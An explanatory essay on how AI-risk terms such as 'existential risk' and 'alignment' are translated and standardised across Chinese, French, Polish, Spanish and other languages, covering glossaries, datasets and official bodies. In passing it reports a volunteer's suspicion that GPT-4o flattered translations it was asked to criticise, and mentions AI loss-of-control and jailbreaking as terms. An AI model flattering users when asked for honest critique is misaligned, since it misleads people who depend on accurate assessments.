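The last column of the table matters because extinction is only part of Bostrom's definition. *What are existential risks (x-risks)?*, an introductory page on AI risk, describes two ways a very capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The AI might wipe people out, perhaps as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or it might lock them into a "perpetual dystopia", in which billions of people could be alive for thousands of years.

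The clearest Chinese and Japanese words for "existential" make it hard to describe an existential catastrophe that everyone survives. Calling such an event a 生存 ("survival") or 存亡 ("survival or perishing") catastrophe sounds contradictory. The vaguer, more philosophical words allow this meaning, but the renderings that newcomers understand best most firmly exclude this half of the concept. Neither the English term nor any of the nine renderings suggests a lost future without further explanation.

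The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* handles this by defining "existential" wherever the meaning matters. The institute, an American non-profit, defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", and mentions extinction as one way this could happen. The definition would keep its meaning in any of these languages because it explains the idea and uses the adjective only as a label.

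The institute also uses the opposite term, "non-existential", which is harder to translate. Its examples of reducing "non-existential catastrophes" are keeping self-driving cars from colliding and keeping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race. In German, *eine nicht existenzielle Katastrophe* would be a callous description of a fatal crash, because the death is deeply *existenziell* for the victim's family. A translator would do better with a phrase such as "catastrophes that do not threaten humanity as a whole".

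### Twenty per cent of the world

A translator can choose the right word for "existential risk" and still convey the wrong concept, because definitions of the term vary. The American glossary from the Brookings Institution's dialogue with Chinese experts defines it very differently from Bostrom. In the glossary, a risk is existential if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, even temporarily. The glossary defines "catastrophic risk" by the same two thresholds, applied to a single nation.

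Suppose a toxin escapes from a factory network run by AI and leaves 1.7 billion people with damaged lungs for life. That is just over 20% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, so the event is existential under the American definition. Hospitals then adapt, the survivors' children are healthy, and a century later humanity is richer and freer than before. The event would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would not be existential under Bostrom's definition, because humanity neither died out nor lost its future.

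The infrastructure threshold is even easier to meet. A fault that shut down most of the world's power grids, ports and telephone networks for a week would qualify, even if they all worked again afterward.

Bostrom's definition may also cover cases that the American one excludes. One example is a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance makes impossible to overthrow, but which maintains the roads and feeds its subjects. For Bostrom, this is a central example of a ruined future. Whether it meets the American definition depends on what "permanently harm" includes, which the glossary does not define. The dictatorship qualifies if harm includes oppression, but it may not if harm means only death and injury, as a military planner might assume.

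| Event | American glossary | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | existential | existential |
| 1.7 billion people permanently injured, followed by recovery | existential | not existential |
| Half the world's infrastructure out of action for a week | existential | not existential |
| Everyone in China permanently injured, nobody elsewhere | catastrophic, on the population count | not existential |
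| A comfortable but permanent world dictatorship | depends on what counts as harm | existential |

For the thresholds in both definitions, the glossary cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith about American defence planning from 1961 to 1969. Pentagon planners at the time wanted to be able to destroy between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, even after a surprise attack on the United States. They judged that the threat of this much damage would deter any Soviet government. The American experts seem to have taken these numbers, replaced killing with permanent harm and industry with infrastructure, and applied them first to any nation and then to the planet.

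This makes the definition more sensible than it looks, and also explains why it matches Bostrom's so poorly. The Pentagon needed a level of loss that a state would do almost anything to avoid. Officials in a military dialogue need a similar threshold. Two governments can at least argue about whether a scenario reaches 20%, but nobody can measure humanity's potential. The old figures, however, were a judgement about deterrence, not an estimate of how much damage civilisation could recover from.

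Using percentages also produces odd results at the national level. An event is catastrophic for Iceland if it permanently harms about 80,000 people, while for China the figure is about 280 million. China has only about 17% of the world's population, so an event that injured everyone there and nobody else would not be "existential" unless it also disabled enough of the world's infrastructure or environment. In ordinary political English, an "existential threat" is one that could destroy a whole country. A Chinese diplomat who learned the word from newspapers would find that, under the glossary's definitions, the destruction of China is catastrophic but not existential.

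The risk that the American experts call existential is closer to what others call a global catastrophic risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) uses that term for anything that could endanger the lives of much of humanity on more than one continent. The Sweden-based foundation's definition sets no percentage and does not require the damage to be permanent. The term would accurately describe the toxin case, and it is much easier to translate than "existential" because "global" and "catastrophic" have plain equivalents in all six languages.

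The terms for the most severe dangers of AI are already confusing in English. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a "divisive and often confusing debate" over how to define and distinguish these dangers. It warns that this confusion could make it harder for policymakers to see which threats AI really poses to national security. A translator should find out how a text distinguishes these dangers before choosing between "existential" and "catastrophic".

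### The Chinese counterpart

The Chinese and American experts wrote their definitions separately. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine of them. The American glossary gained nine entries the following month, apparently including the one for existential risk, so the Chinese experts very probably defined that term too. The procedure did not commit them to the 20% figure, so anyone who translates the American entry into Chinese should label it as an American definition.

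Official Chinese texts give a better idea of how the government talks about the worst outcomes. The September 2025 governance framework, in a passage that Tsinghua CISS reprints, calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that 威胁人类生存发展 (*weixie renlei shengcun fazhan*, "threaten humanity's survival and development"). This phrase mentions both survival and development, while 生存风险 mentions only survival. The pair happens to resemble a later version of Bostrom's definition, which refers to extinction or the destruction of intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development".

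The resemblance is only partial. The Chinese phrase has no equivalent of "permanent" or "drastic", so it would also cover a serious but temporary setback to development. 发展 (*fazhan*, "development") also usually refers to economic and social progress, and Chinese diplomats accuse countries that restrict technology exports of violating others' right to it. A reader in Beijing could therefore take a threat to 发展 to mean something unrelated to humanity's long-term future. Still, the official phrase accommodates Bostrom's second kind of case more easily than the technical term does. It also has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether the toxin that injured 1.7 billion people would qualify.

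Chinese writers can also avoid both nouns. Wang (2020), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in *人工智能风险研究* (*Rengong zhineng fengxian yanjiu*, "AI risk research") about future AI重大风险 (*AI zhongda fengxian*, "major AI risks"), meaning risks from AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Wang argued that existing controls could hardly contain these risks, because ethical constraints and companies' self-regulation would fail and innovation had no forbidden areas. Any official understands 重大风险, but it is a poor substitute because Chinese leaders have used it for years to describe bad loans and local government debt.

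Official statements often name the cause but not the outcome. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements in English, quotes Xi Jinping telling an international AI forum in 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese summary of the international report likewise describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, but uses no term for existential risk or extinction. An English headline that used "existential risk" for either would add a claim, because people could lose control of a system that does only limited damage. However, the absence of the term does not mean that the speakers had dismissed the possibility of extinction.

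### Writing "extinction" instead

Authors could avoid the adjective "existential" by writing "the risk of human extinction", which readers would not mistake for a reference to existentialist philosophy or to a threat to someone's livelihood. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took this approach in a one-sentence statement in May 2023. The statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

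"Extinction" is easier to translate, but translators still have choices to make. German has *Aussterben* ("dying out"), which is used for species such as dinosaurs and can be slow, and *Auslöschung* ("wiping out"), which suggests that someone or something causes it. *Auslöschung* is more natural for a hostile AI but may be too strong for a text that leaves the cause open. Japanese has 絶滅 (*zetsumetsu*), for the extinction of species, and 滅亡 (*metsubō*), which historians use for the fall of dynasties and states. 人類滅亡 (*jinrui metsubō*, "the downfall of humanity") is idiomatic but implies slightly less clearly that everyone dies. Chinese 灭绝 (*miejue*) is about as clear as the English. Spanish readers know *en peligro de extinción* ("in danger of extinction") from posters about the lynx, but this association doesn't weaken the argument.

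Translating "existential risk" as "risk of extinction" leaves out the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A treaty against AI that threatens humanity with extinction would not obviously cover a permanent dictatorship, or a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild. Governments may be happy to leave out the dictatorship, and some would probably not sign a text that included it.

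"Human extinction" can also be too broad for Bostrom's definition, which refers to intelligent life originating on Earth. If people died out but left behind machines with lives worth living, humans would be extinct, but it is arguable whether Earth's intelligent life would have lost its potential. Most readers will find this distinction strange, but some people who write about existential risk care about it a great deal, and a translator of their work should not lose it by choosing a plainer word.

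"Threats to the survival of humanity" is gentler and sounds more natural in a communiqué. It also makes clear whose existence is at stake, whereas "existential" alone could refer to a person, a firm, a state or a species. But it omits the same cases as "extinction", and people use it more loosely. Speakers have called climate change and many other things threats to humanity's survival without meaning that nobody would be left.

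When a text depends on the full concept, the safest solution is to write it out once and use a short term afterwards. In Chinese this could be 人类灭绝或永久丧失发展潜力的风险 (*renlei miejue huo yongjiu sangshi fazhan qianli de fengxian*, "the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential to develop"), followed by 生存风险 in brackets. In French, *risque existentiel* can be written out as *risque d'extinction de l'humanité ou de perte définitive de son potentiel*. Both long forms are too long for a headline, where "extinction" is the better word if the author means extinction and "catastrophe" is better otherwise.

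### What the English term draws attention to

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, has an objection that goes beyond the difficulty of translating the term. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an article for China Daily, begins with a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, in which Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and officials from many countries nodded gravely, but their countries went on competing. Dong asks why not even survival can unite people if the threat is truly existential.

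Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast yield and radioactive fallout, but nobody can prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover, so each party promotes the description that suits it. In Dong's account, the United States speaks of "existential risks" from "frontier models", which puts Silicon Valley's systems at the centre and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe prefers "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", which extend its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong applies the same analysis to companies, and suggests that OpenAI's talk of alignment reflects its research strengths as well as a real problem.

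A faithful translation of "existential risk" can also carry over the priorities the term implies. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, the few companies able to build them take part in every policy discussion, while governments worried about job losses or biased software have to wait for their concerns to be addressed.

But the argument fits "frontier models" much better than "existential risk". Bostrom classified many kinds of danger in his 2002 paper, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The term also doesn't reflect only one country's interests, since TC260 warns in its own framework of AI that competes with humanity for control. Dong's puzzle has a simpler solution, which follows from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Rivals can agree completely about a danger and still race towards it. Everyone could measure the blast of a hydrogen bomb, but the United States and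 the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads because each was afraid of falling behind.

A risk can be real even if people have defined it to suit themselves, and Dong does not claim that this one is imaginary. He calls for solid technical research and contingency plans however the definitions turn out. He also recommends letting several models of governance compete, and considers consensus on a single framework for governing AI risk neither achievable nor necessary. That may be right for governance as a whole, but each agreement still needs a shared definition, because the governments that sign it have to know whether it covers an event that injures a fifth of humanity.

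The article's Chinese introduction on the CISS website uses 新战场 (*xin zhanchang*, "new battlefield") where Dong's English has a new "arena" for international competition. It also avoids translating "existential" by referring only to experts around the world recognising AI风险 (*AI fengxian*, "AI risks").

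## How a rendering becomes standard

Polish has at least four words for *alignment*. A group of Polish effective altruists (members of a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whom worry about AI) debated the translation in their online chat and settled on *dostosowywanie* ("adapting something to a purpose"). Polish Wikipedia uses *zgodność* ("conformity"). A government document used *wychowywanie* ("bringing up children"), and a language model translating an essay used *wyrównanie* ("levelling"). A reader who came across all four would have little reason to think they meant the same thing.

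One translation of a term usually becomes standard because writers copy what they have already read. Volunteers and researchers tend to need a translation first. Dataset builders, diplomats and official language bodies come later, and they differ widely in how fast they work and whether anyone has to use the terms they choose.

### Volunteers and their word lists

机器之心 (*Jiqizhixin*, "heart of the machine") is a Chinese news site that translates foreign papers and blog posts about AI. Its translators kept an internal list of English terms with Chinese equivalents, which they called the 红宝书 (*hongbaoshu*, "red treasure book"). They learned from readers' comments that many terms had no uniform translation, so in July 2017 they put the list online and invited corrections (机器之心, 2017).

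To show why they needed help, the translators gave the example of a paper from the AI company DeepMind about a "differentiable boundary tree", a technique for classifying data. They had translated the term as 可微分界树 (*ke wei fenjie shu*). A reader complained that this was hard to understand without the English and suggested 可微分边界树 (*ke weifen bianjie shu*). Chinese has no spaces between words, and both 可微 and 可微分 mean "differentiable", so the 分 in the first translation could belong to the word before it or the word after it. Adding 边 makes 边界 ("boundary") a separate word, so the 分 can only belong to the word before it. Checking a dictionary would not have revealed the problem, because each part of the first translation was correct.

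The list has since grown to about 2,442 terms. According to 机器之心's *Artificial-Intelligence-Terminology-Database*, the first two editions recorded terms the translators came across in their work, and from the third edition they went through textbooks field by field with the help of specialists. These methods may explain why "alignment" is missing from its alphabetical place. In July 2025, 机器之心's *Letter A* went straight from "algorithm" to "almost everywhere", a phrase from probability theory.

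The list was open to correction, but the same page still mistranslates "ADMET evaluation", a term from drug research, as 毒性评估 (*duxing pinggu*, "toxicity evaluation"). Toxicity is only the T in ADMET, which also covers how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a drug. Anyone could have reported the error, but a reader would need to know pharmacology to notice it.

More recently, a volunteer had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 do nearly all the work of translating a long, jargon-heavy essay on AI policy from English into 17 languages, for roughly $45. The volunteer was fluent in only one of them, Dutch. The model also had to produce a glossary of the important terms in each language.

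The volunteer checked the results in three ways:

- Comparing the model's words for "alignment" with the titles and text of Wikipedia articles on the subject. Most matched, but eight of the languages had no article. In Russian, the model chose выравнивание (*vyravnivanie*, "levelling"), while Wikipedia has согласование (*soglasovanie*, "bringing into agreement").
- Asking another model, GPT-4o, to criticise each translation. It always found something to improve but called the translations mostly fine, and the volunteer suspected it of flattery.
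- Asking friends who spoke Polish, French and Greek. They found the texts accurate on the whole but stiff, and the Greek reader noticed English idioms translated word for word.

These checks are better than none, but the first two are weaker than they look. Claude had almost certainly read the Wikipedia articles during training, so a match shows only that the model follows Wikipedia. The friends mostly commented on how the prose read. A Polish speaker explained that the local community had settled on *dostosowywanie*, which Claude had listed in its glossary as a second choice but never used in the translation. In Danish, Claude switched between the English word and a Danish one.

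The essay also redefines AGI, normally "artificial general intelligence", as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. This works in French, where the three words have the same initials. In Polish the initials are "A-O-I", which the Polish reader found strange because nothing connected them to AGI.

Newer models write better Polish and probably better Greek, but they still can't follow a decision that a chat group never published. A model also spreads mistakes faster than a human translator does, since it can introduce a bad translation of "alignment" into several languages in one afternoon. The volunteer concluded that a glossary curated by people would help a great deal.

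### Dataset builders: one translation per term

Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, tried to supply such a glossary on a large scale. Their dataset, GIST, has about 5,000 English terms with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. They built it as follows:

1. They collected 879 papers that had won awards at leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2023. Meta's model Llama 3 picked out the technical terms, reading no more than 64 words at a time.
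2. They removed abbreviations, terms that occurred in only one paper and anything that was not a noun phrase. GPT-4o then filtered out terms that had little to do with AI, and three experts reviewed the rest.
3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, translated each term after seeing it in sentences from the papers. Only people who did well on a test of ten terms could take part. Each term received ten translations per language.
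4. GPT-4o chose the best candidate from those ten and one by Google Translate.
5. Other workers compared samples of the result with two baselines, which were the translations a majority vote would have chosen and an older set called 60-60, with just over 250 terms.

The dataset also includes terms from existing lists, including the one by 机器之心 and a French lexicon by DataFranca, a Quebec organisation. DataFranca's *101 Mots de IA* describes a working method inspired by Wikipedia. A volunteer's choice of term can therefore end up in a research dataset, and from there in translation software.

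Liu and colleagues first translated the terms with Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate, but the results differed so much that the team used human translators. The second column of figures below shows how often all three machine translations matched. The last two columns show how often raters preferred each dataset when GIST and 60-60 differed. In the remaining cases, they found both translations good or both bad.

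| Language | Terms in GIST | All three systems agreed | GIST preferred | 60-60 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4,844 | 10.1% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| Chinese | 6,426 | 42.7% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| French | 6,527 | 9.9% | 43.6% | 13.8% |
| Japanese | 4,770 | 16.6% | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Russian | 5,167 | 17.9% | 45.0% | 8.6% |

GIST wins clearly in every language, although the comparison covered only 77 to 162 terms in each. The agreement figures are out of date, since all three systems are much weaker than current ones. Better models would probably produce the same translation more often, but that translation might be wrong.

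Raters judged about 200 terms per language on which GPT-4o had overruled a majority of the candidate translations. In French they preferred GPT-4o's choice 30% of the time and the majority's 19%, and the results in the other languages were similar. About half the time they thought both were good. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model is necessary for high quality. That may be right for finding the best translation, but it seems less right for setting a standard. If six of eleven candidates for a term are identical, that word is probably the one people already use, and readers will recognise it. The raters compared two words on a screen, so their preferences are weak evidence of whether anyone had seen either word before.

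The project also tested whether GIST improves machine translation. After a system had translated a passage, GPT-4o mini revised the translation to use the dataset's terms. GPT-4o mini's own French translations of the 60-60 texts rose from 40.8 to 43.9 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference version. But Liu and colleagues had already used GPT-4o to put their own terms into the reference versions, because they considered those terms better. A revised translation was therefore likely to score higher simply for containing the same words. The test shows that software can apply a glossary reliably, but it doesn't show whether the glossary's terms are good.

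Neither "alignment" nor "safety" is among the 150 most frequent terms in the award-winning papers. The list is mostly basic machine learning terms, such as "learning rate" and "loss function". Liu and colleagues used word alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment, to insert terms into finished translations.

GIST assumes one translation for each English term, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A single Japanese entry for "alignment" would therefore have to cover the term's meanings in both language technology and AI safety. "Oracle", which is 121st on the list, has a similar problem, because in machine learning it usually means an idealised source of correct answers, which is not Bostrom's sense.

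Staiano, Monti and Chiusaroli (2026) handle this better in a project on natural and technological hazards. They had several models propose and vote on translations of 281 United Nations terms into French, Spanish and Chinese. Professional linguists and hazard experts then validated the results, and the published list includes synonyms. For a word as unsettled as "alignment", a list of acceptable synonyms with a note on each would be more useful than a single translation.

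### Diplomats: two lists on purpose

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had a different reason for making glossaries. Experts in their unofficial talks on AI and national security, which began in October 2019, soon found that they had no shared definitions. At a public discussion of the project, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Dong Ting said everyone agreed that risks had to be managed but kept having to ask what the risks were.

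The two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could see exactly what the other meant. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, quotes Dong as saying, "It's about understanding why we define things differently." A single agreed list would have hidden some of the most useful information, namely how the teams' definitions differed.

Both lists include the heading "intelligent cluster/swarm systems". The American experts define these as groups of robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) begins instead with a cluster of AI servers under unified control, then defines swarm intelligence, in which many simple individuals cooperate without central control. The definitions probably differ because Chinese uses 集群 (*jiqun*) for both a computing cluster and a swarm of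 drones. If negotiators had agreed to limit "AI clusters", one delegation might have taken the term to mean data centres and the other drones.

The Chinese experts also point out English terms that have no exact Chinese counterpart. The closest Chinese term for "chain of command" is "command relationship". "Meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about weapons, is easy to translate, but it is not an official military term in China and does not appear in any regulation there. The experts attribute it to scholars' papers.

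The largest difference may be over autonomous weapons. In the American glossary, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese glossary reproduces Beijing's division of such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it after activation. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be switched off meets the American definition. Because it lacks one of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon in the Chinese glossary, both governments could support a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" while keeping that drone.

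The Brookings Institution published the first American list on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese definitions in an interim report and two later parts. The Americans drew on government documents where they could, while the Chinese used military reference works and national standards. Neither list has official status, and the Americans expect government policy to replace their definitions as it develops.

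Even reports about the project describe its two lists as one. Xu describes the result as "a shared glossary" that provides a common framework, and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the talks, called it "a common glossary". Forrest also said it helped bring about the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The timing fits, since the glossary came out less than three months earlier, but a funder's opinion is weak evidence of the glossary's influence, and the dialogue had discussed that principle separately.

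The five recognised nuclear powers published a common glossary of nuclear terms in 2022. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS told the Brookings audience that the glossary took ten years of difficult discussions, and encouraged the Chinese and American teams to attempt their own. The nuclear glossary has government backing and gives translators one authorised term in each language. But all five powers must accept each definition, which favours uncontroversial terms and careful wording. Experts within a single country can't yet agree on what "alignment" means, so ten years of negotiation over AI terms would probably produce either a vague definition or none.

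Parallel lists also took time, with the first appearing almost five years after the talks began. They are easier to revise, though, because either team can change its own definition without the other's consent.

### France and Quebec

France has an official procedure for adopting new technical words. According to the Ministère de la Culture (2024), volunteer experts attached to the ministries propose terms to the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française ("commission for the enrichment of the French language"), which consults outside partners and debates each one. The Académie française, the country's language academy, and the minister responsible for the subject must then approve the term before it appears in the *Journal officiel*, the government gazette. Civil servants have to use the recommended terms, but they are optional for everyone else, according to the ministry's page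 for its database of over 6,000 entries.

A rendering can take years to become official. *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), from the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, gives the publication date of each term. *Apprentissage automatique* ("automatic learning") became the official term for machine learning in December 2018, nearly sixty years after the English phrase appeared. *Grand modèle de langage*, for "large language model", became official in September 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. French speakers were already using both terms, so the Commission was largely confirming their choice.

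It has not done so for alignment, as far as the list shows. The entries are roughly alphabetical, and *alignement* would fall between *agent* and *apprentissage antagoniste* ("antagonistic learning", for adversarial machine learning), but it is absent. A separate word list on the Académie's website, Académie française (2024), starts at *analyse de régression*, which comes after *alignement* alphabetically.

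That first entry also shows that an official source does not guarantee a good translation. The list translates "autoregressive model" as *analyse de régression* and defines it as a model that predicts the next values from the previous ones. The definition is correct, and it also describes how most chatbots produce text, but any French statistician would take *analyse de régression* to mean regression analysis, a general method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. *Modèle autorégressif* would have been a clear and easy translation.

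In Quebec, the Charter of the French Language gives the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF) a legal mandate for terminology, according to the office's *Politique éditoriale de la Vitrine linguistique* (2022). Some years ago the OQLF published an AI vocabulary of 85 entries, more than a quarter of them with Spanish, Catalan or Portuguese equivalents. On 7 May 2026 it released a new version with over 200 concepts. Specialists from several universities, a government ministry and the research institute Mila helped check the terms, according to Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026).

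The new vocabulary includes terms from AI safety. Jailbreaking, or trying to get around a system's safeguards, is *débridage* ("unbridling"). It is a good choice because French speakers already use the word for removing the speed limiter from a moped. For AI sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, the office chose *complaisance*. tdhock, the blog of a professor in Sherbrooke, lists it among the author's favourites. *Complaisance* is milder than "sycophancy" and suggests someone too obliging, which arguably suits a chatbot better.

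The OQLF's dictionary had several entries for alignment before the new AI vocabulary came out, all about other things. In one, *alignement* means pulling products to the front of a shop shelf. Others concern lines of text on a page and the shafts of a pump and its motor. Neither Université Laval nor the Sherbrooke blog mentions *alignement* among the new AI terms, but both describe only a selection. CIFAR and others already use *alignement* without waiting for a ruling, and it is hard to imagine the office choosing anything else.

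In the shop entry, the office also discourages "facing", the shopkeepers' English term, because Quebecers are reluctant to use it and often put it in italics or quotation marks. This is a sensible test for AI terms too. If Japanese journalists stopped explaining アライメント (*araimento*, "alignment") in brackets, for instance, that would be good evidence that the loanword had become standard.

The two French-speaking authorities do not always agree:

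| English | France | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| chatbot | *dialogueur* ("dialoguer") | *agent conversationnel* ("conversational agent") |
| deepfake | *infox vidéo* ("fake-news video") | *hypertrucage* ("hyper-faking") |
| adversarial | *antagoniste* ("antagonistic"), of learning | *adverse* ("opposing"), of an attack |
| prompt | *instruction générative* ("generative instruction") | *requête* ("request") |

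The French Commission explicitly discourages *agent conversationnel*, but the OQLF's entry *outil d'intelligence artificielle* uses it as an ordinary word in its examples. Quebec's government has had more success with *hypertrucage*, which the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor's *Les mots de l'année* (2026) lists among the words that marked 2025. The Catalan terminology centre has a matching word, *hipertrucatge*. France's term for "deepfake" is also less accurate, since a deepfake may be a fake voice recording or a video unrelated to news.

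The Commission checks whether people use its words. Its report on 2023 includes case studies of *mégadonnées* ("big data") and *mot-dièse* ("hash-sign word", for hashtag), and its *Rapport annuel d'activité en 2024* (Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, 2025) returns to terms published in 2014. Ten years is a reasonable time to wait before judging whether people have adopted a word, but it is too long to wait before replacing one that has failed, because by then people will have got used to something else.

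Withdrawing a term can take longer still. The OQLF publishes a list of official terms it has withdrawn. *Audit* was official from 1997 to 2013, and *Amérindien* ("Amerindian") from 1997 to 2020, when the office pointed readers to *Premières Nations* ("First Nations") instead. Withdrawal does not always mean a word was wrong, since the list also includes *anchois* ("anchovy"), withdrawn after 38 years.

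### Spain and the European Union

Spain has no close equivalent of the French Commission. For the Spanish column of its list of fifty terms, the Commission relied on two computer scientists at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, while established terminology centres supplied the Catalan and Basque. English terms are accepted more readily in the Spanish column, which lists both *deepfake* and *ultrafalso* ("ultra-false"). It sometimes gives two Spanish options, such as *antagónico* and *adversario* for "adversarial". Both *alineación* and *alineamiento* are used for "alignment", with no comparable body to choose between them, and the EU's translators have added *armonización*.

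The European Union's translators share a terminology database called IATE, whose entries carry a reliability rating. But the wording of laws matters most, because later laws, contracts and court rulings repeat it. The EU has 24 official languages, and every language version of a regulation such as the AI Act is equally authentic, so the English text has no priority even if the negotiators worked mainly in English. The Spanish phrase *armonización con la intención humana* therefore has the same legal standing as "alignment with human intent".

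If the versions differ, a court may not simply pick the clearest one or the one most countries share. In the leading case, from 1969, a German named Erich Stauder objected to a scheme that sold surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. The German text required buyers to present a coupon with their name on it, which he found humiliating, but the French text required only an "individualised" coupon. The European Court of Justice held that nobody could read one version in isolation. It compared the versions, considered the scheme's purpose, and adopted the less burdensome reading, which didn't require a name. In its 1982 CILFIT judgment, the Court added that EU law has its own terminology and that a legal concept may mean something different in EU law than in national law.

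A French company therefore couldn't rely on the looser meaning of *contrôle humain* in the AI Act, because a judge would also consider the other language versions and the article's purpose. A dispute over *armonización* is less likely because the word appears in a recital, which helps interpret the law but imposes no duties.

The rule protects people from a bad translation mainly if they can afford a lawyer. An engineer in Seville who reads only the Spanish text will still misunderstand the word. The EU can publish a corrigendum to correct a single language version, which is the proper remedy for a plain mistake. A corrigendum is harder to use for a word such as *armonización*, which is a poor translation but not clearly wrong.

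### Which kind of maker to follow

| Maker | Speed | Authority | Consistency | Correcting a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | hours to months | none | low between groups | easy, once somebody notices |
| GIST | about a year behind the newest papers it covers | none, but software can apply it | high, with one translation per term | needs a new edition, and copies remain in use |
| Brookings and Tsinghua | almost five years | unofficial | two definitions, deliberately | each team can revise its own |
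| Nuclear powers | about ten years | five governments | one agreed list | presumably needs all five again |
| France and Quebec | often years after the English term | binding on the French administration | high within each, lower between them | often takes decades |
| EU legislation | as long as the law takes | binding on everyone it covers | equal force, different words | a corrigendum, or interpretation by a court |

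By the time an official body considers a term, it can usually only approve the word that volunteers and journalists have made familiar, or recommend another that may not catch on. The French state backs *dialogueur*, for example, but the word still has to compete with *chatbot*. A translator with a choice should therefore probably use the law's term when writing about the law, and otherwise the word that researchers in that language already use.

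A rendering is easiest to correct in its first year or two, when a comment from one reader can be enough, as with the boundary tree. Zhao's proposal to use 安保 (*anbao*) for security would replace a word that has been in use much longer, and no institution backs the proposal. Its best chance may be a list such as 机器之心's, where a change doesn't need a minister's signature and dataset builders may copy it.
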